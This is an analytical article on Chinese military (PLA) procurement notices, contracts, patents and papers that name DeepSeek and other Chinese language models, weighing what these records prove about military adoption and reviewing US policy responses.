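PLA units have been asking suppliers for DeepSeek's models since at least March 2025, mostly for work at a desk or in a command post. One known request, for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, is fairly similar to the P60 case. None of the published records shows that soldiers have used a DeepSeek model in the field.

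### What each kind of record proves

The PLA runs a public procurement website where units post what they want to buy. A notice is good evidence of demand, because a unit had to write down the requirement, but the unit may cancel the purchase or find no company able to do the work. In November 2024, for example, the PLA asked for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, and Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied them.

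A contract shows that the unit chose a supplier and agreed to pay, though the product may arrive late or work badly. Patents and research papers are weaker evidence of use because they show only that someone had an idea and, at best, tested it.

Public records are also a skewed sample of the PLA's AI purchases. The PLA is unlikely to advertise the most secret ones, so office software probably makes up a larger share of the public records than of the PLA's actual AI spending. Analysts, however, tend to quote the most striking notices, which makes office software seem less common in the records than it is.

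### How many notices name DeepSeek

In their Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post reprinted, Baptista and Potkin counted a dozen notices from PLA entities in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek. Only one mentioned the Qwen models from Alibaba, DeepSeek's larger rival. In a Jamestown Foundation article published the same day, Cheung and Lau found "dozens" of notices over six months that specified tools based on DeepSeek's models. These counts probably overlap, since Jamestown had given Reuters its research in advance. Reuters could not verify all the notices Jamestown had seen.

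Cheung and Lau acknowledge that dozens of DeepSeek notices are few for a website that posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate it would post about 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred DeepSeek notices would be one in 45,000. Most of the others presumably have nothing to do with computers, so the share is a poor measure of DeepSeek's place in military AI. Still, a few dozen requests are weak support for DroneXL's statement that the PLA was deploying the technology "at scale".

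The largest review so far comes from CSET. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick (April 2026), draws on thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents from the previous three years. They present the article as a preview of longer studies and do not say how many of the documents name DeepSeek. They write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, but concede that public documents don't allow comprehensive claims about adoption. Because the procurement documents are requests, they support that concession better than the claim of active adoption.

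Two committees of the US House of Representatives added more notices on November 20, 2026, in a joint report, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report is mainly about American companies that build Chinese models into their products, but the Indian news agency IANS highlighted its military records in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In the oldest, from October 2024, the PLA sought the GLM models of another Chinese developer, Zhipu, so it was already shopping for commercial language models three months before DeepSeek released R1 and became famous.

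One notice may appear in both collections. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 request from a unit in Anhui Province for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practice attacking and defending computers. The unit wanted it to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a cyber-range notice that uses the same two phrases. IANS dates that notice to July 10 but gives no year. It could be for a second range, a later stage of the same purchase or the same project under another date, so it is safer to count the two notices as one.

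### What the units wanted

These are the requests that McFaul and Bresnick and IANS describe in enough detail to compare:

| Date | Models named | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Use on a military office network, with local adaptation | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | Cyber range | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling | McFaul and Bresnick |
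| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document work, flight-path and image analysis | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May, apparently 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents | IANS |
| July 2, apparently 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
| No date given | DeepSeek | Command of a group of unmanned vehicles | McFaul and Bresnick |
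| No date given | DeepSeek | "Psychological attack" and propaganda | McFaul and Bresnick |

The unit that posted the August 2025 request wanted a single system to translate, extract key facts from documents, answer questions and draft text, all tasks that civilian offices also want a language model to do. It also wanted flight-path analysis and image comparison, for which a text-only model such as R1 would need other software.

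The May project required all four model families to run on an internal military network without internet access. An open-weight model can do this, unlike a model that runs only on its developer's servers. This is a simpler explanation for the PLA's interest in DeepSeek's models than any special suitability for military work.

Several of the buyers seem to treat DeepSeek as replaceable. Reuters found twelve notices for DeepSeek and one for Qwen in 2025, but in the later records from the House report, units name both models, and the medical system could use either. These requests do not fit well with Army Recognition's statement that the PLA was "standardizing on DeepSeek", although they are only a handful of notices that congressional staff chose.

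The request for the unmanned group is the closest to the P60. McFaul and Bresnick think such a system could help coordinate drone swarms. In a command system, the model would more likely assign tasks than steer vehicles, much like the mission manager in Landship's research plan. It could run on a server at a command post instead of on a vehicle.

Neither collection contains a notice for a language model on board a supply vehicle, so the P60 is an unusual case. It also seems to have come about differently. The notices start with a unit's need, whereas Landship announced the P60's software without naming any military customer.

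Reuters also saw about two dozen notices and patents for AI that would let drones recognize and track targets or fly in formation. Reuters did not say that all of them involved DeepSeek, and software can recognize targets in video without a language model.

### Who wins the contracts

Cheung and Lau report that private companies have won most of the PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. They suggest that state-owned firms are more cautious and slower to adopt new technology. Landship is also a private firm.

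Their main example is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company from a coal-mining region in northern China that may work on classified projects. It won one of the largest of these contracts. Its defense contracts, all for AI hardware, run to tens of millions of renminbi (ten million is roughly $1.4 million). Much of the money in a "DeepSeek contract" may therefore pay for servers on which the supplier installs a model that anyone can download for free, and DeepSeek need not receive any of it.

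The servers use both Chinese and American chips. 100 Trust relies mainly on Huawei's processors, and Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 more PLA contractors were claiming to use only Chinese hardware. But the laboratory that wanted DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B also asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to export to China. Baptista and Potkin reviewed patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven other universities with defense ties, and found 35 that cited Nvidia's A100 and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia answered that small numbers of second-hand chips enable nothing new and that China has more than enough chips of its own for military purposes. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but could not estimate how much of it the PLA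 uses.

### Papers and patents

Chinese researchers describe more ambitious uses of DeepSeek than PLA buyers do. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions about small, slow, low-flying targets, usually other drones. According to Cheung and Lau, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology expect DeepSeek to combine radar, satellite and drone data so commanders can react faster in electronic warfare.

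Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is strange because planners working at that rate would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, which is too short for real planning. The system would have assessed about 208 scenarios a second, too fast for a large language model to have written out its reasoning on each one. More likely, an ordinary simulation did most of the assessment and DeepSeek set up the scenarios or summarized the results.

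The clearest report of actual use comes from a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters. He said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, and he praised its potential for aeronautical research. Unlike a procurement notice, this is a first-hand account of work already under way, but it concerns engineers at a state aircraft company rather than troops.

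Chinese military researchers have also trained their own models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, found that researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as training material. This is distillation, the method DeepSeek used to make the small versions of R1. The researchers wanted small, specialized models that run locally without vast computing resources, according to a summary of the Reuters findings, *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). Such a model would suit a vehicle better than the full R1.

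### Does DeepSeek support the military willingly?

The US State Department told Reuters in October 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" help to the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services and would probably continue to. Republican committee chairmen repeated the charge in a letter to the Pentagon that December. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), the official who made the charge had said that DeepSeek appeared in more than 150 procurement records of the PLA and other entities.

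Those records are weak evidence that DeepSeek supports the PLA "willingly", because a PLA unit can use an open-weight model such as R1 without the developer's help. According to the House committees' own investigation, Airbnb runs customized Qwen models for customer support, yet both Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Baptista's findings likewise don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic support the PLA.

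The State Department may have better evidence that it has not published, such as intelligence about contracts or meetings. The House committees offered similar evidence about Zhipu, reporting that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. IANS reports no comparable finding about DeepSeek.

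DeepSeek did not answer Reuters's questions about military use, but its model licenses differ on whether they allow it. It released R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software for any purpose, so a PLA unit that runs R1 does not violate the license. The original V3 and Janus-Pro came under DeepSeek's own model license, which prohibits military use, so Landship's plan to put Janus-Pro in military vehicles conflicted with DeepSeek's terms. DeepSeek dropped that license for V3 with an update in March 2025.

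The PLA laboratory that requested DeepSeek-70B probably meant the largest of the distilled R1 models, which DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. Meta's terms also prohibit military use, with exceptions for the United States and some of its allies. Neither company's ban is likely to stop a Chinese military buyer. DeepSeek is not known to have enforced its ban against anyone, and it seems very unlikely to sue the PLA.

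### How Washington has responded

The broadest American restriction on DeepSeek's products is based on concerns about data and software security, not military use. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security disclosed an order, dated July 24, that tells federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026). The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek. According to *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the department's reasons are that user data could reach the Chinese government and that the software may contain malware or security flaws. China's foreign and commerce ministries accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, according to *China vows to firmly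 protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026).

The December 2025 letter asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its list of "Chinese military companies." In June 2026 the Pentagon published an update with 188 companies, including Alibaba, which develops Qwen (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*). It is unclear whether DeepSeek is on the list. Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the label (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*). Zhipu is on a different list, the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

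In their November report, the House chairmen urged the government to extend its restrictions to other Chinese models and to set a standard that would let buyers see which model a product uses. These rules could protect American users, but they would not stop a PLA unit from using weights it has already downloaded. McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter chip controls instead, because slower progress at DeepSeek and its rivals would leave the PLA with weaker models. Chip controls could affect future models, but not the copies of R1 already on Chinese servers.
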